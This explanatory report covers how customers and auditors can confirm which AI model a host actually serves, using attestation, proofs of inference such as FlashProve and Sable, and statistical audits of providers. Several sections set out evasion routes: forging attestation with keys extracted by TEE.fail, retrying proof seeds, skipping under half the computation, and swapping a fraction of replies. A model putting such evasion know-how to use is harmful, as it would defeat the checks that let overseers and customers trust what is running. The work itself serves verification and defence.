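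F's log of released keys would be useful to E. If every key belongs to one version of the weights, the log shows which versions each machine could run and from when. If a machine held the keys to two versions at once, E couldn't tell from the log which version it used for a particular summary.

### Private Cloud Compute, where the user's device checks

Apple has no outside model owner to satisfy, but it wants to convince users that their data is safe on the servers it uses for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's announcement of the system, argues that the usual security model for cloud services isn't good enough. Researchers can inspect a phone's hardware and software, and Apple has no special access to the phone. The announcement promises to bring that security model to the cloud.

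The check therefore takes place on the user's device. Each server has to attest to its software, and the device sends data only if that software appears in a public transparency log, according to Apple, as quoted in Willison (2024). In the example, E's computer would check D's evidence before sending each note, and wouldn't send the note if the software wasn't in the log. The check doesn't involve a key service or require an auditor to be available.

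Apple, however, writes the server software, decides what goes into the log, and writes the software on the device that does the checking. It could therefore still list a program that copies users' data, but this would be risky because outsiders can examine everything in the log and Apple can't quietly remove an entry.

How much protection this gives depends on what outsiders can examine. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that run on a Mac with Apple chips and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use them to list the releases, download their programs and check that the log is consistent. They can also start a release in a simulated server, send requests to demonstration models, and modify and debug the software. Apple also published a security guide and the source code of selected components, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud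 Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

The simulation that researchers run on a Mac differs slightly from the software on Apple's servers. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* mentions "minor modifications", and Apple says that it adapted the start-up process and the core of the operating system, while the programs on top run identically. Researchers using the simulation could therefore miss a fault in the parts that Apple changed, though they can still download and study the binaries for each release.

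Researchers may have to wait for the software images. A post on the German site ComputerBase reproduces Apple's promise to publish each image within 90 days of adding it to the log, or once relevant software updates are available if that comes first. A release could therefore handle users' data for up to three months before anyone outside Apple sees it. Apple couldn't then publish a cleaned-up version instead, because the log already contains the original's measurements, but researchers would find any data leak only after it had happened.

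It is much less clear that the log covers the model weights. Apple's promise names the operating system, applications and all relevant executables, which don't include weights, and researchers can run only demonstration models. The log fixes the weights indirectly if the server software compares them with a digest stored in its own measured files. Otherwise, Apple could replace the production model without changing the log. Private Cloud Compute gives users a strong reason to believe that published software handles their data, but Apple's promise doesn't establish that they can use it to confirm which model wrote a reply.

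The security company Trail of Bits saw a related problem as soon as Apple announced the system in June 2024. In *PCC* (2024), it agreed with the cryptographer Matthew Green that nobody knew which machine-learning code Apple would release for audit. Apple partly answered this four months later, when it published its tools. Trail of Bits also described its own attacks on running AI software, one of which uses a malicious pickle file to replace a model's weights as the program loads them. If a server's approved software opened such a file, the server could pass attestation with every program genuine and still end up with different weights. There is no sign that Apple's software opens pickle files, but B and F should reject any loader that accepts them.

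In November 2025, Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. In *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, one forecaster gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a service by mid-2027. The post adds that such a service can protect the company's weights as well as users' requests, because a thief would have to break the same defences to get either.

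For B, D and E, the systems differ mostly in who has the power to say no:

| System | Who sets the reference values | Who checks the evidence | Who can revoke approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Custody Manifest | Builder and custodian, by signing the manifest | The custodian's key service | The custodian, by refusing renewal |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs design | The model owner, after all parties have audited the loader | The key service and, for private data, the user's software | Whoever controls the key service, for machines that start later |
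| NVIDIA's reference arrangement | The model owner defines them and a key-release authority holds them | The key-release authority | The key-release authority |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple, through the public log | The user's device | Presumably Apple, through updates to its servers and devices |

None of them stops D from switching the machine off. NVIDIA says that confidential computing does not protect against an operator who refuses to provide the service.

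### Physical attacks since 2025

All these checks assume that only a genuine enclave can sign evidence. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix showed that this assumption fails if an attacker can open the server. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, uses a device that reads the traffic between the processor and its memory. The device costs less than $1,000 in ordinary electronic parts, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

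The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's current enclave technologies, including a recent AMD feature meant to stop attacks on encrypted memory. In some cases they obtained the attestation key, which the processor uses to sign its evidence, from fully updated machines that counted as trustworthy. This also compromised NVIDIA's system, because its GPUs rely on the main processor's enclave. With a stolen key, the researchers could run AI programs without any protection and still pass attestation.

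Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, also placed a device between processor and memory, but SecurityWeek reports that they worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the newest servers use, so buying the latest machine doesn't protect a customer from it.

Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. NVIDIA's documentation lists physical attacks and side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or memory traffic) among the threats that its confidential computing doesn't cover. So the makers never promised protection against someone who physically tampers with the hardware, and a buyer who reads only the word "confidential" could easily miss that.

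The gap is worst in the arrangement that OPAQUE promotes, where the customer runs the model on its own premises. WCM is meant to protect the model from the customer, but the customer can open its own servers. If D extracts the attestation key from one machine, it can sign evidence that contains the approved measurement f93b, F's latest challenge and a public key of D's own. F's service accepts this evidence and sends the key that decrypts the weights, which D can then use on any computer. Refusing the next renewal won't help B, because D now has a decrypted copy that no approved software will wipe. Help Net Security also notes that the signature is equally valid whether the chip or a thief made it. OPAQUE refers to the published research on such attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

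If somebody discovers the theft, the chip's maker can revoke the stolen key and F's service would reject it from then on, but D has no reason to report its own break-in.

Sealing still protects B against people who can't touch the hardware, such as an outsider who hacks into D's network or an employee of D who administers the servers remotely. They would have to defeat the enclave some other way. The risk is also lower if the machines are in the data centre of a large cloud company that has no interest in B's weights and limits who can enter the building. It is much higher if the host is a small company that competes with B. For models that states might try to steal, the RAND report cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic requires enclaves that resist physical attacks, and the Intel and AMD systems broken by TEE.fail don't meet that requirement.

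D could also use a stolen key against E by impersonating an approved enclave, reading the patients' notes and summarising them with a cheaper model. The researchers attacked Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't directly apply to Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips. But E is far more likely to rent a machine from D that has an Intel or AMD processor. If E can't trust whoever has physical access to that machine, it can't rely on attestation alone to establish which model wrote a summary, and would need a proof that doesn't depend on a trusted chip.

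## Proving which model wrote a reply: FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof of inference could fill this gap. D publishes a commitment to the weights, answers E's request, and attaches a proof that the committed weights produce that answer. E can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. The check doesn't rely on a key inside a chip, so opening the server doesn't help D forge a proof. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that makes such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters.

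### Checking a calculation without repeating it

A language model spends most of its time multiplying numbers by its weights and adding up the results. Checking this arithmetic takes much less work than doing it. In an invented example, a layer turns two numbers, *a* and *b*, into 2*a* + *b* and 3*a* + 4*b*. D runs the layer on two inputs and gets one number wrong.

| | First | Second | 3 × first + 2 × second |
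|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 2 | 5, 3 | 13, 12 |
| Correct outputs | 4, 11 | 13, 27 | 38, 87 |
| D's claimed outputs | 4, 11 | 13, 28 | 38, 89 |

The layer only multiplies and adds, so its output for a mixture of inputs must be the same mixture of the separate outputs. A checker runs the layer once, on the mixture (13, 12), and gets (38, 87). The same mixture of D's outputs is (38, 89), so at least one of those outputs is wrong. With a thousand inputs, the checker would still run the layer only once.

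D must not know the multipliers 3 and 2 in advance. Otherwise it could raise a number in the first output by 2 and lower the corresponding number in the second by 3, and the errors would cancel. Proof systems therefore compute the multipliers by hashing what D has already claimed. If D changes a claim, the multipliers change too.

E can't run the layer because it doesn't have the weights, so D has to show that its claims fit the weights it committed to. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve encodes its data with a Reed-Solomon code and hashes the result into a Merkle tree. The code adds redundant values that make two different sets of weights differ in a large share of positions, so checking a few random positions almost always exposes a false claim. D also mixes random numbers into the data so that the positions it opens don't reveal the weights. For steps that involve more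 than multiplying and adding, such as turning scores into probabilities, FlashProve uses fixed tables, and the proof shows that D looked up the right entries.

Until recently such proofs were far too slow for large models. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes them as historically many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, with the gap closing over the past two years. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites two systems from 2024: ZKML, which took about an hour on a model with 81 million parameters, and zkLLM, which took 13 minutes on a model with 13 billion. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, describe a system that Lagrange Labs calls the first to prove a language model's full inference. Since zkLLM came earlier, that claim depends on what counts as full.

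### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on a four-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models use only some of their weights for each token (about 17 billion of 400 billion in Maverick). FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models.

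| Step | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes; E downloads 6.5 MB |
| Making proofs on one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | About 72 times as much overall, 94 times at the heaviest load |

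Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports the same results, rounding the last row to between 70 and 95. But both outlets rely on Anthropic's own measurements, and Song lists the technical report as not peer reviewed.

The baseline in the last row is prompt processing, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, so the row doesn't show the overhead relative to ordinary serving. A server reads all the tokens of a prompt together but writes its reply one token at a time, so writing takes more GPU time per token. The overhead would therefore probably be lower than 72 times if measured against a whole request with a long reply. It would still be far too high for D to prove every summary at today's prices.

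The speed of 110 tokens per second also depends on batching. Solberg says Anthropic measured it in batches of 24 requests, and at that speed a full batch takes nearly four minutes. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), a preprint that happens to share the model's name, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds, or about 17 tokens per second. D could send each summary immediately and the proof a few minutes later, which is fine for an audit but less so for a doctor who wants to check a dose before acting on it.

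E could feasibly check the proofs. Using 24 threads instead of one saves only four seconds per proof, so E should check 24 proofs at once, one per thread. If the threads don't slow one another down, checking 10,000 proofs would take about two and a half hours. The proofs would take up 188 gigabytes, so E would probably delete most of them afterwards.

Even so, FlashProve is much faster than the earlier system VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's report as cited by Infobae. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but it hasn't published its code.

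The *Maverick* preprint avoids the computation that proofs require by having the customer's computer check the server's multiplications, much as in the table of mixtures above. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes, the customer stores only 3.3 gigabytes, and the server does no extra work. However, 2.1 of the 3.3 gigabytes are the model's embedding table, so the owner has to give the customer part of the model.

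### Whether the software does what the mathematics promises

FlashProve comes with two programs for checking proofs. One is written in C++ and meant for everyday use. The other is much slower and is written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. The team also used Lean to prove that honest proofs pass, that false ones almost never do, and that proofs don't reveal the weights.

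These guarantees don't automatically extend to the C++ program, though it agreed with the Lean one on every test proof. Help Net Security adds that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might not match exactly, so someone has to review the Lean statements by hand.

The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantee. This matters little to E, because a faulty prover can't make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it matters more to B, whose weights a faulty prover could leak. Infobae reports that the time D takes to make a proof could also reveal something about the weights, a possible leak that Anthropic left out of this version. FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture.

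### How long a commitment lasts

D can use one commitment for about 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security and Infobae, or 688,127 batches, according to Solberg. These figures are consistent if each batch holds 24 requests, since 688,127 × 24 is about 16.5 million. If D proves each request separately, the commitment presumably covers only 688,127 requests.

The limit comes from hiding the weights. Each proof opens some positions of the encoded data, and the random numbers mixed into that data can disguise only a limited number of openings. One H100 making full batches continuously would take almost five years to reach the limit, while a thousand would take less than two days.

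Committing again takes only another 39 minutes, but the new commitment uses fresh random numbers, so it looks unrelated to the old one even if D hasn't changed any weights. Someone E trusts must then confirm that both commitments are to the same model.

### Why none of 192 replies matched

FlashProve proves what an integer version of the model would write. A proof needs exactly one result for each step, but floating-point arithmetic on ordinary servers can round differently from run to run, so Anthropic's team replaced it with integer arithmetic.

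The integer and floating-point versions of the model often disagree. Anthropic's team took 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference and checked whether each token was the integer model's top choice. Ticong reports that none of the replies matched at every position. The team scored these replies without making full proofs. A mismatch doesn't mean that anyone swapped the model.

The result is less surprising than it sounds. Solberg reports that on two sets of text, the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If disagreements were independent and occurred at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would have a 0.932^100 chance of matching in full, which is less than one in a thousand. The real chance is probably somewhat higher, because a model's top choice tends to have a higher probability in its own replies than in text written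 by others.

D could use a looser rule that accepts tokens close to the integer model's top choice. Such a rule would accept either "know" or "have" in the example from Yuan and colleagues, where the two were almost equally likely. It might also accept either of two doses if the model gave them similar probabilities. Ticong warns that passing this looser check doesn't establish how the text was generated. D could write a summary with a cheaper model and run the approved one only to make the proof, and the summary would pass as long as its words stayed within the rule's limits.

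E also has to check which part of the reply a proof covers. By default, FlashProve proves only the one token that follows the window of up to 1,024 tokens. It treats everything earlier as given, including any part of the summary already written. Anthropic also tested checking every token in a reply and found no measurable difference in speed, so E should insist on that. Solberg points out that even then, a reply that D has cut short passes as a shorter reply. If the doses come last, D could leave them out and still have a valid proof.

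A window of 1,024 tokens holds roughly 750 words of English, and many medical notes are longer than that. The proof covers any instructions in the window, so if D secretly told the model to skip the doses, the proof wouldn't match the prompt that E sent. But D would have to show E its system prompt even if D had a good reason to keep it private.

### Sable: serving the integer model

D could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model. Sable, which Solberg built at MoonMath.ai, works this way, and his tests give some idea of what D would give up.

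On one GPU with 32 requests at a time, Sable's serving software generated text at 79% of the speed of the same model in FP8, a common eight-bit format. With a single request it was slightly faster than FP8. The loss of accuracy may matter more:

| Qwen2.5-32B compared with its 16-bit version | FP8 | Sable's integer version |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in perplexity | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Points lost on the MMLU exam | At most 0.2 | 1.4 |
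| Points lost on school maths problems | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The integer version of the related model Qwen3-32B also answered in a different style from the 16-bit version. On the same kind of maths problems, it opened 527 of its 1,319 answers with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. F therefore couldn't rely on tests of B's original model and would have to test the integer version that D serves.

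A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it ends, so D can't drop the doses from the end. It also covers random sampling, using a seed derived from a random number that E supplies. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model on the same tokens.

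Part of the difficulty is keeping the numbers small. Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime number. If the prime were 31, 33 and 2 would count as the same number, and D could report 2 when the right answer is 33. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion. One sum inside a model can reach 537 million, and later steps can push the total higher, so Solberg had to add limits to every step to rule out such substitutions. FlashProve uses 64-bit numbers, so totals can grow larger before this problem arises.

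Sable doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so he intends the system for open-weight models. With open weights, anyone can compute the commitment directly from the published files, and it remains usable no matter how many proofs are made. F could also re-run a reply itself, since it can get the weights. E has no GPU that could run the model, but it can check a Sable proof in 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core, after downloading 106 to 477 mebibytes (a mebibyte is slightly more than a megabyte).

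### FlashProve-Next: checking samples of the real computation

Despite its name, FlashProve-Next is the work of one independent researcher, Liang Song, not Anthropic. Song objects to proofs about an integer model because providers don't run one. If an honest provider's normal software picks a different token from the integer model, the provider can't produce a proof. The failure also reveals information, because it depends on calculations inside the model that are supposed to stay secret.

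In Song's design, D runs its normal floating-point model and records intermediate results. After the reply is finished, D commits to the whole record. A hash of that commitment selects random blocks of the computation and random steps of the text generation for D to prove. The proof recalculates each selected block and allows for normal rounding. Rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next because each recalculation starts from the inputs D recorded.

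D also commits to much more of its configuration than it does in FlashProve, including the tokenizer, number formats, templates, hidden system prompts, sampling rule and stopping rule. If D deleted the line asking for every drug and its dose, the new prompt would not match the commitment, and E could detect the change without reading the prompt. Song says this check doesn't depend on which blocks the hash selects.

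The protection for the computation itself does depend on them. If a share σ of the computation is wrong and D has to prove *k* random samples, the chance of catching at least one bad sample is:

1 − (1 − σ)^*k*

| Share of the computation that is wrong | Samples | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 99.9999% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 99.4% |

In the first row, D escapes about once in a million tries. That isn't safe enough, because D makes the proof on its own machines and can keep changing a random number in its record to get new selections of samples until all of them are good. Song therefore uses 105 samples in each of three groups by default. For one group with σ at 0.5, each try succeeds with probability 2^−105, so even 2^64 tries give D a chance of about 2^−41. If an outside party chooses the seed for the selection, D has less room to retry, and 153 samples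 in total are enough for a weaker guarantee.

Song's defaults guarantee detection only when at least half the computation, or half the generated tokens, is incorrect. D could skip just under half the work on every reply, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that real cheating is cruder. If D switches to a cheaper model, every block is wrong. When Song simulated a host that had compressed all the weights, 68% of the matrix computation failed the check. A host that mixes two models to stay below the limit needs both in memory and saves less than half the cost.

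That is a fair answer for a host that wants to save money, but it doesn't help against an attacker who wants to change one dose. If one token in a 300-token summary is wrong, the same formula gives 105 samples about a 30% chance of catching it, and D could keep trying until the samples missed it. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof, and D could still change one token in ten.

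Song also describes a way to skip far more of the work while staying under the limit. D could set the stored results for the earlier part of a text to zero above a certain layer, which keeps the later layers consistent with one another. He estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, with only around 4% of the computation counted as wrong. Nobody has measured how badly it would damage the replies. Song excludes this method because a host would only use it to fool the proof, but a dishonest host might want to do that.

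Even with sampling, the proofs are still slow to produce. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a proof with 153 samples took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as generating the reply. For a model with four billion parameters, Song used only six samples, and for one with 30 billion, he proved a small component rather than a full reply. In tests on the smallest model, the checker accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 attempts to cheat. Across 1.85 million blocks from five models, no honest work fell outside the tolerance for rounding. These are encouraging results for one person's preprint, but Song hasn't yet completed the proof that his fastest version keeps the weights secret.

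| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that D must serve to get matching replies | Integer version | Integer version | Its normal model |
| Largest model tested with full sampling or none | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but not fully proved |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Cost of proving | 72 to 94 times prompt processing | 41 to 50 times inference | About 103 times inference |

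Song suggests proving only about 1% of replies. D would commit to all of its records before learning which ones it has to prove. Suppose D secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of E's 10,000 notes. If E demanded proofs for 100 notes chosen at random, it would have a 99.4% chance of catching D. The same approach would work for FlashProve if D served the integer model, and it would cut the average overhead from 72 times prompt processing to 0.72 times. E would have to treat a missing proof as a failed one, since D could otherwise blame a technical fault whenever E picked a note written by the cheaper model.

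### Which model the commitment stands for

A valid proof shows that a reply fits the committed weights, but D could have committed to a model that is cheaper to run from the start, and every proof would still pass. Ticong therefore says customers must get the commitment's identifier from a trusted party that vouches for the model. B could vouch for the model by signing the commitment together with the digest of B's release, provided B computed the commitment itself or checked D's.

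F can help even if B never shows it the weights. F sends its test notes to D's service and asks for proofs of the answers. If those proofs and the proofs for E's summaries all pass against the same commitment, the same weights produced the answers and the summaries. F's results from March would then still apply in June, as long as the rest of the configuration hadn't changed. Infobae lists this kind of check first among the uses Anthropic proposes. The others are detecting a compromised server, proving which model carried out a safety analysis, and helping regulators who require companies to serve only approved models.

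According to Song's summary, Gong, Liu and Li's *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a proof with hidden weights also doesn't establish that the model does as much computation as its advertised size implies.

A proof also doesn't keep anything secret from D, which needs the weights to make the proof and reads the notes to summarize them. If B wants to protect its weights from D, or E wants to protect its patients' data, they still need sealed machines, with the risk of physical attack. With a stolen attestation key, D could read the notes, but the proof would still prevent it from passing off a cheaper model's summaries as the approved model's.

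E can't order any of this from Anthropic yet. Ticong reports that Anthropic hasn't announced any plans to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services, and that the FlashProve repository is labeled an unmaintained research artifact. Ticong also reports that the company had earlier explored a different verification method in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. For now, most customers of hosted models can judge which model they are using only from its replies.

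## Testing a hosted model from outside: comparing providers of the same model

Arena is a website where users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, its leaderboard included "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a variant of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Meta had released a different version for download, so people who chose Maverick for its rank and downloaded it didn't get the ranked model.

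In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, changed its leaderboard policies to prevent similar confusion, and promised to rank the downloadable version as well, which it could do only because that version's weights were public.

Hospital E has a similar problem. F's test results apply to whatever D served during the test, but D might serve E something else. If F has a trusted copy of C's file, it can send the same prompts to that copy and to D's service and compare the replies.

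### Comparing two sets of replies

F can't expect identical replies, because sampling and rounding make replies vary even when providers are honest. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead tests whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model with the same settings.

The auditor sends each prompt several times to both sources and counts how often two replies to it have the same token in the same position. If D runs the approved model, one of D's replies should resemble one from the trusted copy about as closely as two replies from the same source resemble each other. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures any shortfall:

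MMD = average matches within the trusted set + average matches within D's set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Here is an invented example with two replies from each source:

| Source | First reply | Second reply | Matching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | take one tablet daily | take one tablet nightly | 3 |
| D's service | take two tablets daily | take two tablets nightly | 3 |

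Pairing each trusted reply with each of D's gives 2, 1, 1 and 2 matches, an average of 1.5. The statistic is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. With enough replies, it would be close to zero if both sources ran the same model.

To judge whether 3 is unusually high, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets and recalculates. Four replies can be split into two pairs in only three ways, which give 3, 0 and −3. A value of 3 would occur by chance one time in three, so F would need many more replies before accusing D.

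Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten replies each, up to 50 tokens long. In simulations, the test detected compressed and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time, with a 5% chance of flagging an honest host. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) The test was much worse at distinguishing a 16-bit model from a 32-bit one. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass over 1,000 examples, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested with Wikipedia text. F would therefore have a fair chance of noticing if D had fine-tuned the summariser without telling anyone.

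### Audits of commercial hosts

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular company. All were supposed to serve one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 endpoints, meaning their replies differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision.

| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
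| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale | 13 | 0 |

Each test cost less than a dollar. Prompts about coding and general questions exposed more differences than Wikipedia passages did, so F should test the summariser with medical notes.

A flagged endpoint may still be running the right model. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies varied less than they should have, which a different sampling setting could explain. Together had a clean result, but Liang co-founded the company. The paper discloses this connection and says that Together didn't learn of the research before publication.

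These results are more than two years old and are weak evidence about the same companies today. Newer audits cover resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the equality test to three "shadow APIs", which sell access to other companies' models, and uses the official services as the trusted source. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both failed the test on maths and science questions. A separate method that identifies models by their characteristic answers also suggested a mismatch. According to the paper, passing the equality test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the samples it compares.

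*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit for gateways, which pass customers' requests on to models elsewhere. The audit flagged a gateway 78% of the time when it replaced the model on every request, and only 8% of the time when it used the correct model with a small temperature change. The paper's conclusion that the audit can tell a substitution from an honest change of settings is too generous, because the audit also flagged 61% of cases in which only the model's reasoning effort had changed and 60% of cases in which the temperature was 0. It also estimated that the gateway had swapped the model on 53% of requests when the true figure was 100%.

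According to *API-TAIL* (2026), honest hosts choose their own temperature, sampling cut-offs, default system prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a host with a single reference set-up can easily mistake these choices for a different model. F should therefore agree with D in advance on which settings are approved, and test against all of them.

### What a dishonest host can get away with

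In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied hosts that try to avoid detection. They tested several detection methods on models compressed to eight bits, a common way to save money, and considered how a host might defeat each one.

| Test | Result on eight-bit copies | How a host could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on each model's writing style | About 50% correct, no better than guessing | Compress the model |
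| Asking the model who it is | At most its family and developer | Give it another name in the system prompt |
| Model Equality Testing | Weak on smaller models, better on larger ones | Swap only a fifth of the replies |
| Benchmark scores | Mostly too close to tell apart | Recognise benchmark questions and send them to the right model |
| Comparing log-probabilities | Strongest signal of the five | Stop returning them |

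Compressing a model changes its writing style far less than replacing it does, so the classifier is better at detecting replacement. In an earlier study that Cai and colleagues cite, the same kind of classifier was right about 98% of the time when distinguishing different models, and about 80% of the time when distinguishing larger and smaller models of the same series.

Equality testing did much worse here than in the original paper. On smaller models, it caught the eight-bit copy less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is also how often it flags an honest host. It worked better on larger models, but its detection rate fell to about 5% when the host swapped only 20% of the replies. Gao and colleagues' median of 77.4% also covers cruder changes, such as four-bit compression. However, they found that the test worked well on eight-bit copies too, so the two papers don't fully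 agree.

Benchmarks failed to distinguish Llama 3 70B from its eight-bit copy because their scores differed little. The original scored 78.2% on the MMLU exam and the copy 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the copy did better, with 33.2% against 29.6%. Comparing replies at temperature 0 also failed, because across 100 prompts the hosts' replies never exactly matched those from Cai and colleagues' own copies.

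Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its tokens. They show small changes in the weights even when the text stays the same. But of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four returned no log-probabilities and two returned only one per token. The auditor also needs the weights to calculate reference values.

D could defeat a public benchmark by recognising its questions, so F should send unpublished notes that look like E's, preferably through E's own account. Even so, Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users reliably catches a determined host. They recommended hardware attestation, which in their test reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 requests at a time. Several months later, TEE.fail showed that someone with access to the server can forge the attestation evidence.

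### Moonshot's comparison of Kimi hosts

Hosts can also serve a model incorrectly by accident. After Moonshot released its Kimi models, users reported unexpectedly low test scores. Moonshot attributes a significant portion of these cases to wrong sampling settings, but further tests showed widespread differences between its own service and other hosts.

In 2025 Moonshot released a tool for comparing hosts of Kimi K2. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it replays a fixed set of prompts and compares each host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's service. One measure is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 100 requests and D's does on 90, of which 72 are among Moonshot's 100. D's precision is then 72/90, or 80%, and its recall is 72/100, or 72%. The combined score, F1, is 76%. Moonshot's tool also measures how many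 calls have the right format.

Results varied widely between hosts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference. Moonshot's standard and faster services made 1,286 and 1,301 valid tool calls on the same 4,000 requests, while the vLLM set-up with the mismatched chat template made only 218.

vLLM had dropped a setting that tells the model to begin its reply, and it converted empty messages into a form the template couldn't handle. It also discarded valid tool calls whose labels had an unexpected format. Moonshot corrected the template, the engineer who had found the faults proposed changes to vLLM, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. The F1 score was then 83.6%.

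Another 318 calls still failed, often because the model tried to use tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's service has a separate program that blocks such calls, which vLLM lacked. A host with the right weights and template could therefore still score below Moonshot.

The verifier currently has six checks. The first tests whether the host enforces the required sampling settings, and the others cover two kinds of image task, long maths answers, tool calls and coding. Moonshot says the long maths check detects damage from compression that short benchmarks miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also lets hosts test new models before release, and it plans to publish a leaderboard to give them a reason to fix their mistakes.

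Moonshot has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it competes with the hosts it tests. In its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it cites an outside test by Andon Labs as confirmation that its own service is better at tool calls. The public test prompts can reveal honest mistakes, but a dishonest host could recognise them.

Other companies have found similar differences with other models. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison of hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Scores varied most on maths problems, even though each was an average of 32 runs. According to a personal blog post by ndurner, *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, the versions on Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI trailed the best host by about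 10% on those problems, though reported scores later improved.

Some of these tests now affect which hosts receive requests. In October 2025, OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts, began offering routes to the hosts that did better on its measures of tool use (Clark, 2025, *Provider Variance*). Oliva (2026) reports in *Auto Exacto* that these routes raised scores on two tool-use benchmarks by 10–20% compared with ordinary routing. OpenRouter now re-evaluates hosts about every five minutes, so a host that breaks something in an update could lose business the same day.

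### Re-running replies with the weights

F can run a stricter test if it has the weights. It feeds D's prompt and reply into its own copy of the model and checks whether the model would have produced that reply. This takes much less compute than generating a new reply, because the copy processes the whole text at once, as it would a prompt.

D can use the method in *TOPLOC* (2025) to record a fingerprint of the model's internal values while the model generates text. The fingerprint contains the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer and their positions, compressed to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 300-token summary would need about 2.6 kilobytes. F recalculates the values and accepts differences up to a fixed limit, so ordinary rounding doesn't count against D. In the paper's own tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms.

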